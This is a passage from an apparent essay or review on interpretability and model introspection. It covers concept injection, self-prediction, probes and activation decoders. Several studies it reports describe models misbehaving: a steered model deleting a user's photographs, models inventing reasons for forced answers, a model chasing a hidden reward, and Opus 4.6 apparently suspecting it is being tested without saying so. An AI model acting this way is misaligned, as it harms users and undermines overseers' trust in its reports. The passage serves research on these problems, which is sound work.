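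Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear maps, but this assumes that the network stores the information linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks do not always do so. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that, during training, the success of linear maps followed the model's progress at the task more closely than the success of nonlinear maps did, but they admit that they cannot turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. Testing the map on new names is a better safeguard, because a map that has picked up a real step in the network's procedure should work for those names as well. In another of their experiments, the nonlinear map performed poorly on names that were not in its training data.

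Sutter, Yao and colleagues later found that linear maps can mislead too. They tried to make the model Pythia-1B fit an absurd rule of grammar that uses "is" for a man and "are" for a woman. The model did not follow this rule, but they trained a map that rotated its activations and then adjusted only two coordinates linearly. Swapping one of these coordinates between sentences made the subject's gender control the verb, because the map had connected a direction that separated men from women with an unrelated one that affected the verb. They call the result a *parasite feature*, and prove that a linear map can produce one whenever both directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart.

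They found the same thing in the plausible case of addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, they located a two-dimensional part of the activations that controlled the carry when its values were swapped. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average, so the model's addition seems to have hardly depended on it. This evidence is strong but not decisive, because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, and a real carry feature might exist in a nonlinear form.

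They also plotted how the output changed as they varied the activations along those two coordinates. In the two parasitic cases, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produced plural verbs. This check is useful because it shows whether the network's unedited activations lie where the explanation requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction between an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model and one whose steps also match the model's internal steps.

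The Othello results hold up better against this criticism. An alignment map is trained on the effects of swapping, so training can construct a direction that has the desired effect. Nanda and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board, and adding the directions it found correctly changed the network's predictions of legal moves. A direction could affect an unrelated output by coincidence, but coincidence is very unlikely to produce the right moves across a thousand different edits.

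*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps may connect the same network with the same algorithm, so finding one does not show that it is the only correct one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes that a match is correct and examines which changes of coordinates would preserve it. Researchers could use its results to determine when steering a concept keeps its meaning after such a change, but they would first need a reason to trust the original match.

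### Contents that no intervention separates

Interventions can sometimes distinguish contents that labelled examples do not, because they add evidence about a state's effects to evidence about its causes. Suppose a direction in a model's internal states marks familiar truths. To test whether it stands for truth or for popular belief, a researcher could push the state for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" towards "true", then ask the model what the capital is and what most people abroad think it is. If only the answer about popular opinion changed, that would count against the direction standing for truth.

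Changing a network's internal states can distinguish rival contents only when those contents would lead to different behaviour. In Othello, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played on it, apart from the four central squares, which start with discs on them. Nanda and colleagues found that the "empty" direction was close to the opposite of what the first layer writes when a move is played (average cosine similarity −0.862), so the direction might mean "this square is empty" or "nobody has played here". When they erased a disc from the network's internal state, the network made the right predictions for an empty square. No edit could distinguish the two readings, because the rules allow the same moves under both.

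It is even unclear whether the states are about discs, because a program generated the 20 million training games and nobody played them on a board. One could say that a state represents a black disc on E6, or only the fact that the moves so far would have put one there in a physical game, and the predictions are the same under both interpretations.

The theories of content that conflicted over the frog also conflict here. Neander emphasises what a state has the function of responding to, which favours "nobody has played here", since the first layer builds the direction from the list of moves. Millikan emphasises what the systems that use the state need, which favours "this square is empty", since a player can only move to a free square. The experimenters know every number in the network and can change any of them, but they would still need a theory of content to choose between these two interpretations.

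## Evidence from asking models about their own states

Othello-GPT can only output moves, so nobody can ask it whether an internal state means "this square is empty" or "nobody has played here", but a language model can reply to such a question. If its reply came from access to the state, the reply might be a new source of evidence about the state's content, and it would show that some networks can introspect.

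Models can imitate the way people describe their thoughts, so a fluent reply is not enough to show that a model is reporting its own state. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where they know what state a model is in and can change that state without changing the text the model reads.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state. Two of the four are *accuracy*, which requires the description to be true, and *grounding*, which requires it to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model describes itself as a transformer because it was trained to, the description is accurate but not grounded.

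*Internality* requires that the influence not run through the model's own earlier output. A model that keeps mentioning the sea might reread its sentences and infer that something is making it think about the sea, but any other reader could infer the same.

*Metacognitive representation* requires something in the model to register the state before or while the model reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because that is now the most likely word. The sentence would be true even if nothing in the model had registered the state before it produced the word.

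Other researchers define introspection differently. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), require only that a self-report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the two. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues object that this definition would count a model as introspecting when it draws conclusions about itself from its own transcript. They require a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

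### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment produces a known state and asks the model about it:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words: v(bread) = h(bread) − mean h(other words).
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it. Ask whether it detects one on this trial and, if so, what the thought is about.
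4. Add αv(bread) to the activations at that layer, from just before the trial starts until the end of the reply.
5. Compare the replies with those from trials in which nothing was added.

He tested several Claude models with 50 words. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition is meant to ensure internality, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the rest from its own output.

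Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought. A model with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials, so the rate is low but not necessarily zero.

Most trials failed. After weak injections, the model usually denied detecting anything, while after strong ones, it talked about the concept and ignored the question. In one case, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

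The successes are limited evidence about content. The vector for "bread" comes from moments when the model was about to talk about bread, so it might represent bread or a plan to discuss it. Researchers score the self-report against their own label, so the answer "bread" counts as correct either way, even if the label is wrong. Lindsey acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings other than the intended ones.

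Another of his experiments uses this link with plans. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the answer an accident. If he injected the "bread" vector while the model processed the original sentence, it tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced answer had no such effect. The model's later statement therefore depended on a record of its earlier state, not just on the conversation.

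### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested models' self-knowledge by having them predict their own behaviour. They asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about a prompt the model had not yet answered, then ran the prompt to check. They fine-tuned Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number and kind of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time.

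GPT-4o is the more capable model, so general ability does not explain the gap. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4 per cent) than Llama predicted GPT-4o (36.6 per cent). More training examples did not close the gap.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. But the models could not predict features of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

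The failures on long answers fit Binder and colleagues' suggestion that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second letter. Someone can find out how she would finish a proverb by running through it in her head, but this tells her little about the states that produce her answer. Lindsey prefers to call this ability to predict one's own answers self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to states.

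Song and colleagues tested 21 models for introspection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They compared the probabilities each model gives to sentences with its answers when asked which sentence is grammatical. A model that knows the grammar should give "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here". If the model also consults that knowledge when it answers, its answers should match its own probabilities, quirks included, better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage.

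Song and colleagues, according to Lindsey, explain results like those of Binder and colleagues by saying that models predict similar models better and that every model is most similar to itself. This is a serious alternative, but it is compatible with self-simulation. A copy of Ava's brain could predict her answers by working out its own, and this wouldn't show that Ava lacks access to her thoughts. Also, only Binder and colleagues trained their models in self-prediction. Together, the two studies suggest that models can learn to use their own processing to answer some questions about their behaviour, but do not generally use it when people ask about their knowledge of grammar.

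### Asking after the injection has stopped

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector was still present while the model replied. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the fixed first part of a conversation, then switched the injection off and asked the model whether one had taken place. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the injection could affect the answer only through the calculations that a model saves from earlier words and reuses later.

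When the model was asked a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The researchers also applied the model's final output step to earlier layers to see which word was most likely at each layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layer 60 of 64, but fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The model may have access to its earlier states that training or later processing keeps out of the output. However, the test shows only that a word is likely at the inner layers, not that anything in them represents an earlier thought.

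Those inner layers also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best wording, "programming" could be identified from the layers almost every time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but "cats" and "bread" could never be identified.

The effect is fragile. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted towards "yes", by up to 25.8 points. Under some wordings, they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. The helpful document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The original model did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as retraining, so its answers did not depend on what kind of change had taken place.

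### How models locate an injection

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task whose answers need no interpretation. They gave a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which position they had altered. They took the answer from the model's first output token, before it could read anything it had written. The chance of guessing the position is 10 per cent. Across six ways of labelling the words, average accuracy was 44 per cent for a Llama model, 54 per cent for a Qwen model and 66 per cent for a Gemma model. These figures are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well.

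The rate of false alarms varied widely. When the labels were shuffled digits, the Llama model correctly answered "none" on only 13 per cent of the trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues then traced the answer to attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information from one word to another. Restoring 32 "gate" heads to their normal values suppressed reports of a change. Redirecting one or two "router" heads in a later layer towards another word often made the model name that word's position instead. This is good evidence of grounding, because it identifies a route inside the network from the altered state to the report.

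Information about the position is available with little or no training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a similar task with nine sentences to versions of OLMo 3 32B saved during training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of training, the model's answers were right 89.6 per cent of the time. With random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels.

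The injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network, and training teaches the model to use it. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success does not imply a general ability to inspect internal computation. The model may still have limited access, just as a person who can tell only which of her arms is cold has some access to the state of her body, even though she cannot describe her liver.

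### Simpler explanations of the reports

Injecting a concept vector might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". Hahami and colleagues found this bias in their own experiments, according to Rubin and colleagues. Lindsey tested for it by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the number of "yes" answers did not rise. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the share of "yes" answers rose from 20 to 42 per cent with injection, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. A bias towards "yes" may account for much of the evidence from yes-or-no questions, but it cannot explain how a model picks the right position out of ten.

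Perhaps the model detects that something is wrong without detecting what. Rubin and colleagues report that Lederman and Mahowald found models that could detect a disturbance but not reliably identify its content. Some of Lindsey's results fit this explanation. A reversed concept vector produced claims of detection about as well as the original did, but the words the model then named followed no pattern. Singh and colleagues argue that general anomaly detection, or cues in the input, could produce some apparent introspection, and that researchers should look for a separate process that represents the state as a state.

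Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report meets the other criteria. They also found that random vectors of the same size did not help the models locate the injection, so the disturbance alone was not enough. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) adds that the components responsible for detecting anomalies also help models report signals that arise naturally, which is evidence that these components do more than react to tampering.

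This reply is a reasonable defence of the word "introspection", but a report of an anomaly is no evidence of what the anomalous state represents. Similarly, a driver may correctly notice that the engine sounds odd without knowing anything about the fault.

A model might also use a persisting state without representing it as its own. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that someone asked whether she believes it will rain usually thinks about the weather, not about her mind. Similarly, a model with a lingering "bread" vector may answer a question about its thoughts with whatever topic is most active. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got some of their best results by asking vaguely whether a concept seemed particularly salient, a question that fits this explanation well.

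The last two explanations can be combined. An alarm produces "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and the vector's ordinary tendency to make the model talk about bread then adds "about bread". Both parts of the sentence are true and depend on the injected state, but the model need not contain any representation of *a thought about bread*. Lindsey finds only the detection surprising, since models steered with a vector typically talk about its concept anyway. If this combined explanation is right, naming the concept is the same kind of evidence about content as any other effect of steering.

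### An injected "pain" state that models do not report

Models' reports about their own states have so far been unreliable but sometimes correct. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a state that has large effects on models' behaviour but almost none on what they say about themselves. Ferrara used a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found by comparing sentences about pain with matched sentences about fear, sadness and other things. They reported that adding this direction made specially trained models choose to delete a user's photographs. "Pain" is a label for the direction, and neither study shows that a model feels anything.

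Ferrara added the direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. He then asked, in a new turn, whether anything had changed, offering the options pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. He used three models, two of them also in versions trained not to deny having feelings. For each report he made three comparisons:

- The same procedure with nothing added shows how often the model raises a false alarm.
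- Random directions, scaled to disrupt the output as much as the pain direction does, show whether the model reacts only to disruption.
- The same transcript without the injected state shows what the model can infer from its own altered words.

The last comparison tests internality, or whether the model's report depends on its internal state. If the model names pain just as often when it has the words but not the state, the state added nothing to the report.

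Inducing the state added almost nothing to the models' reports of pain. The smaller models never reported pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining combination, a Llama model named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. The larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, named it in none of 2,880 trials. Removing the trained denial of feelings didn't help. Under one wording, it made one model call its state "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90 per cent of trials, including those in which no state had been induced.

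The question may have come too late, after the direction had stopped directly influencing the model, so Ferrara kept it active during the question and the reply. At about the strength used in the original work, models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of reports about itself, but it also did so 38.3 per cent of the time when judging the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The direction was affecting everything Llama said about emotion, including its reports about itself. Across all models, the rate for self-reports exceeded the rate for this control by at most 2.2 percentage points.

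The information was still present in the model. Just before the model replied, a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 per cent from the altered text alone. Ferrara also trained a small add-on to report the state. He kept the text identical in every condition so that only the internal state could reveal the answer, and the models with the add-on named the state correctly on every new task.

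The trained reports were narrow, however. In another test, he trained the add-on on six directions and tested it on five others. It named the six perfectly but almost never named the new ones, and in the Qwen model it called sadness "pain" every time. It may have learned a separate name for each of the six directions, or a more general skill limited to the six answers rewarded in training. Either way, the add-on may have created a route from the state to the words, so its success does not show that the original model already had an unused route.

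The state's effects on action were large. Ferrara let Qwen2.5-32B choose between two buttons, one of which would delete the user's photographs. The figures show how often it deleted them:

| Direction added | The other button turns on a lamp | The other button does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pain | 80.2% | 56.2% |
| Sadness | 29.2% | 55.9% |
| Fear | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Random | 22.5% | 18.8% |

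The effect was specific to pain only when the alternative was a harmless action. In an earlier version of the task, which described the harmful buttons as bringing relief, much of the effect also came from the model's preference for whichever button the prompt described first. The model chose the button that deleted the user's files in 67.3 per cent of trials when the prompt described it first and in 9.4 per cent when the prompt described it second. In the same version, the model made 373 harmful choices under the pain direction and did not name pain in any of the reports that followed.

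### What a silent state can be about

These results count against inferring that a model has no state to report because it reports none. The state carried information and changed what the model did, which roughly meets Harding's first two conditions, yet the model failed to mention it despite being fluent in English. If aboutness is a matter of information and causal role, a network can have states that are about things without being able to report them.

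What this state is about remains unclear. Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel:". With the pain direction at a medium strength, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". Words for physical pain, such as "hurt" or "ache", appeared in none of the 160 completions he collected across all directions and strengths. He also found that the direction responds about twice as strongly to pain described in the first person as in the third. "Self-directed badness" may describe it better than "pain", in which case a model had some reason to decline to call it pain. But the models mostly answered that nothing had changed, which was wrong whatever the state is called. They also failed to report the state when allowed to describe how they were freely.

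The blindsight patient D.B. could not report his state either, but he did well when experimenters made him guess. Ferrara gave the smaller models two options and no way to answer "nothing". In the main set-up their answers did not shift towards pain, even though a probe could detect the information and it affected which buttons they chose. On this measure the models had less access to their state than D.B. had to his.

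None of this shows that the state has F, the feature people notice in their own thoughts. Mendelovici could treat it as a tracking representation or as a conscious state that the system is unaware of, like the perceptions of the driver on autopilot. The lack of a report is compatible with both views.

The experiment is also limited because the researcher inserted the state, and states that arise in ordinary use may behave differently. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, while Lindsey found the best reports in much more capable models. The failure to report also varied by state, since Qwen models sometimes gave slightly more probability to the right label for joy, calm or the ocean.

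### People who misreport the causes of their choices

People can also be wrong about themselves but speak so fluently that the error is hard to notice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

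In another experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of observers who knew only the situation. The explanations and guesses were often very similar, even when both were wrong, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying common theories about what influences people. Binder and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for models, testing whether a model knows more about itself than a well-informed outsider does.

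The stockings study is closest to the cases in which a model gives a false reason for something it did, as when it made up an explanation for having said "bread". It differs from the pain study because the shoppers knew which stockings they preferred and were wrong about why, whereas the models in the pain study failed to report the state itself. Nisbett and Wilson did not deny that people know a good deal about their current sensations, feelings and plans.

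Nisbett and Wilson's experiments don't undermine Mendelovici's definition, because someone who is wrong about why she thought of Tide can still notice that she is thinking of Tide. Shoppers in another of their experiments gave false explanations for their choice of stockings, but nobody concludes that shoppers have no preferences. It is fair to judge networks by the same standard, so a model's false explanation of its behaviour doesn't prove that it lacks contentful states.

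### Whether a self-report could give a network its own paradigm case

Suppose a future model accurately reports an injected thought about bread, in a way that meets all of Lindsey's criteria. Could the model then define aboutness as people do, by attending to that state and saying "I use 'aboutness' to mean *that* feature"?

To refer to the content of a model's internal state, a self-report would have to pick out the right feature of that state. The models of Zou and colleagues named position 6, which requires information about where a change occurred but not about what the changed state represents. Researchers could test this better by varying the content and strength of an injection separately, replacing "bread" with "cake" on some trials and doubling the "bread" vector on others, and asking the model which had changed. If the model succeeded with concepts it had never encountered in training,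 its reports would at least distinguish content from strength.

A further difficulty is that the model learned the word "about" from human text, though people also learn it from others. In Sellars's story, Dick learned it from Jones, and his words became reports because Jones corrected him until they depended on his thoughts.

Ordinary training does not correct language models' reports about their internal states. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) points out that models do not directly observe these states during training, and he proposes training them on checkable questions about those states. For example, some models are divided into parts called experts, and one can ask such a model which of 256 experts it ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". The text gives no easy clue to the answer, but a researcher can look it up.

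This would supply the correction that Jones gave Dick, but only for facts that researchers can already verify, and they cannot check what a state is about in that way. To train a model to report content, they would have to reward it for agreeing with their own labels, so it would learn from their examples rather than its own. Such training can go badly wrong, as it did with the model that learned to call every instance of sadness "pain".

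One could instead train a model on text that never describes thoughts as being about things, and see whether it described its own states that way. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a similar test for machine consciousness. A positive result would be striking, because imitation could not easily explain it. A negative result would show little, since a person who grew up without hearing such descriptions might not invent them either.

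If borrowing the word from human speakers is enough, a model could use "about" to refer to F even if none of its own states have F, just as someone who has never seen gold can refer to gold. To fix the word's reference by pointing to one of its own states, the model would need a state that has F. An accurate report of a thought about bread shows that the model has access to some state connected with bread, but that state might only track bread and cause the model to talk about it, without having F.

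## Evidence from decoders that put internal states into words

Ferrara's probe could detect a state that the models did not report, but a probe can only output labels that its designer supplied. A *decoder* is a language model, often a copy of the model being studied, that takes activations as input and describes them in sentences. It could identify content that no researcher had thought of, but it could also produce a plausible description that has little to do with the state.

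### Decoding without training

Activation patching normally copies a vector between two similar sentences. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun and colleagues copy it into a prompt that invites a description. For example:

1. Run a model on a text about the United States and save the activation vector at the last word.
2. Give a copy of the model the unfinished sentence "The currency used in x is".
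3. Replace the activations at "x" with the saved vector and let the copy finish the sentence.

If the copy writes "the dollar", the vector probably identified the country. It need not have contained any information about money, because the copy learned in training which currency Americans use.

The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tried a readout of this kind on scientific documents. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt began as if introducing a scientific abstract, the model's continuations carried some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition. One likely reason is that ordinary training does not teach a model to interpret vectors supplied this way.

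### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Pan and colleagues dealt with this problem in a method called LatentQA, which trains the decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks. The decoder receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each question mark before the question holds a place for one activation vector v. At each of these places, the researchers add v to the decoder's own activations h:

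h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |v| is the length of v. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the decoder learns which way the vector points but not how long it was. Training then adjusts the decoder's weights to make the target answer more probable. The researchers used about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Example question | Source of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | Another language model |
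| Classification | Is this statement true? | Labels in existing data sets |
| Context prediction | Which words came before or after this? | The text itself |

The researchers tested the decoders on models that other people had trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever stating it. The word did not appear in the text, and the decoder had been trained only on activations from the original model. The decoder named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.

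They also trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a name and asked the decoder for facts such as the person's favourite food. The best decoders for the openly available models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies. The decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. The researchers had assigned the facts without regard to the names, so the improvement is evidence that the decoders extracted something from the activations. The decoders still missed most of what the openly available models had learned, since those models answered over 80 per cent of direct questions correctly.

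Karvonen and colleagues warn that their decoders often answer with little basis. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds problems with both the LatentQA examples and the context-prediction task. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers, text the model itself wrote, and a stronger injection.

### Answers from the decoder's own knowledge

A decoder can answer correctly even if all it learns from another model's activations is what text that model read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by giving an ordinary copy of a Llama model the original text and the question, but no activations. This baseline averaged 64 per cent on six kinds of fact, the same as a LatentQA decoder and well above Patchscopes (38 per cent). With a Ministral model, the baseline scored 68 per cent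 and the decoder 61.

This baseline is similar in purpose to control tasks for probes. High scores on these questions show that the activations preserve the text, but not that they contain anything the model added to it. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most of the questions, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the decoder.

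They then used invented people, as Karvonen and colleagues later did. The LatentQA decoder named the right country of origin 72 per cent of the time when the people's names were typical of their countries. Its accuracy fell to 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the countries. It fell to zero when they invented both the names and the countries, although the model under study had learned the facts.

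In the most revealing test, the researchers taught the invented facts to the decoder but not to the model whose activations it read. The decoder still gave the person's invented favourite food 45 per cent of the time. There were at most ten possible foods, and guessing evenly among ten would be right only 10 per cent of the time. The decoder probably read the name from the activations and supplied the food from its own training.

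Karvonen and colleagues show that a decoder can sometimes do better than this. But someone reading a single description cannot tell which parts came from the activations and which from the decoder.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions. One model, the verbaliser V, turns an activation into a description, and another, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of this error:

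L = |h − R(V(h))|²

The trained systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among activations, where 0 per cent is the result of predicting the average activation every time and 100 per cent is perfect reconstruction.

Because the reconstructor turns words into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes elsewhere in the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructed activations. This worked about half the time, and the new endings mostly used "mouse" or "house". But a vector made from a text that repeatedly mentions mice might promote the word "mouse" in any context.

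Another edit avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its hidden instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd numbers, and steering with a random vector had less effect. Since the edited words named neither kind of number, this is better evidence that the description matched something the model was using.

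The descriptions also contain many false details. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable. These checks test claims about the text, which anyone can read, rather than the computation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false. If the text is a recipe and the description mentions dogs, the description is probably wrong about the computation, but it could still be right.

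Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 places in each transcript and looked for references to a test in the decoder's descriptions of the model's internal states. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5 per cent of transcripts had such a description, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. In real coding sessions, the method flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Those two cases suggest that the descriptions may sometimes reflect testing as a topic of conversation rather than the model's belief that it is being tested.

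### Tracing a description back to its examples

The word "rabbit" in the couplet's description can be traced back through a few steps of training. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut. They trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation at the cut. It therefore learned to write "rabbit" for activations from texts whose summaries used the word, and Claude had learned the word largely from human writing. The summary described the text, and nobody checked whether the activation represented a rabbit.

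Training for reconstruction could not have supplied the word's meaning by itself. Let c be a code that swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" throughout a description, so that applying it twice restores the original. If the verbaliser applied the code and the reconstructor undid it, the result would be:

R(c(c(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Every rabbit would now appear as a mouse, but the error would be exactly the same. Exchanging Mars and Venus raised the same problem for causal-role theories. Here, the summaries and a penalty on drift in the wording keep the ordinary meanings in place. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

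Question-answering decoders take their words more directly from their training data. In one LatentQA example, a user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the decoder is asked how the assistant engages the user. The target answer mentions the paradoxes and says they spark curiosity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a commercial language model wrote both the instructions and the answers in this data set. The word "paradox" therefore came from the instruction, but the model added "curiosity" based on its prediction of how such a conversation would go. A decoder trained on this example learns to mention curiosity whether or not the activations represent it.

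Because a decoder learns from labelled statements when to answer "yes" to "Is this statement true?", its answers, though in fluent English, do no more than a truth probe to separate what is true from what is widely believed.

### States that a model can and cannot put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues investigated which internal states a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which requires no labels or trained decoder. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes to the activations affect the final layer at the same word and at later words. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. The lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

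lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

The matrix W and the function norm belong to the model's usual output step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word has its own direction, and *J-space* is the researchers' term for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions.

They used the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They made concept vectors much as Lindsey had and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Swapping one concept's inside part for another's put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the outside parts,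 rescaled to the same size, did so 5 per cent of the time, and this effect disappeared when they also stopped the outside part from affecting the relevant J-space directions. The results were similar for injected thoughts, so a small part of a concept vector may produce most of the reports that Lindsey observed.

The lens's directions have some built-in link with speech, because the researchers defined them by their effects on words. More surprisingly, the J-space also matters for silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

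Other tasks, such as continuing a passage, did not depend on the J-space. Given a Spanish passage, the model could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed these answers to "French" and Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every case, so a word can be readable in a state without affecting the task at hand.

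A line-breaking task gave an even clearer result. When the model continued a passage with lines of roughly equal width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, counts appeared, and changing them changed the answer. Information the model uses outside the J-space can therefore become reportable when a question requires it.

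So a state outside the J-space can still be useful, and its content may still be expressible in words. The state that guides line breaks carries information and affects behaviour, which is enough for it to count as a representation on some tracking theories. But researchers cannot determine from the model's report what that state is about. If every line breaks after 52 characters, "46 characters used" and "6 characters left" fit the state equally well. Researchers could distinguish these readings by varying the line width.

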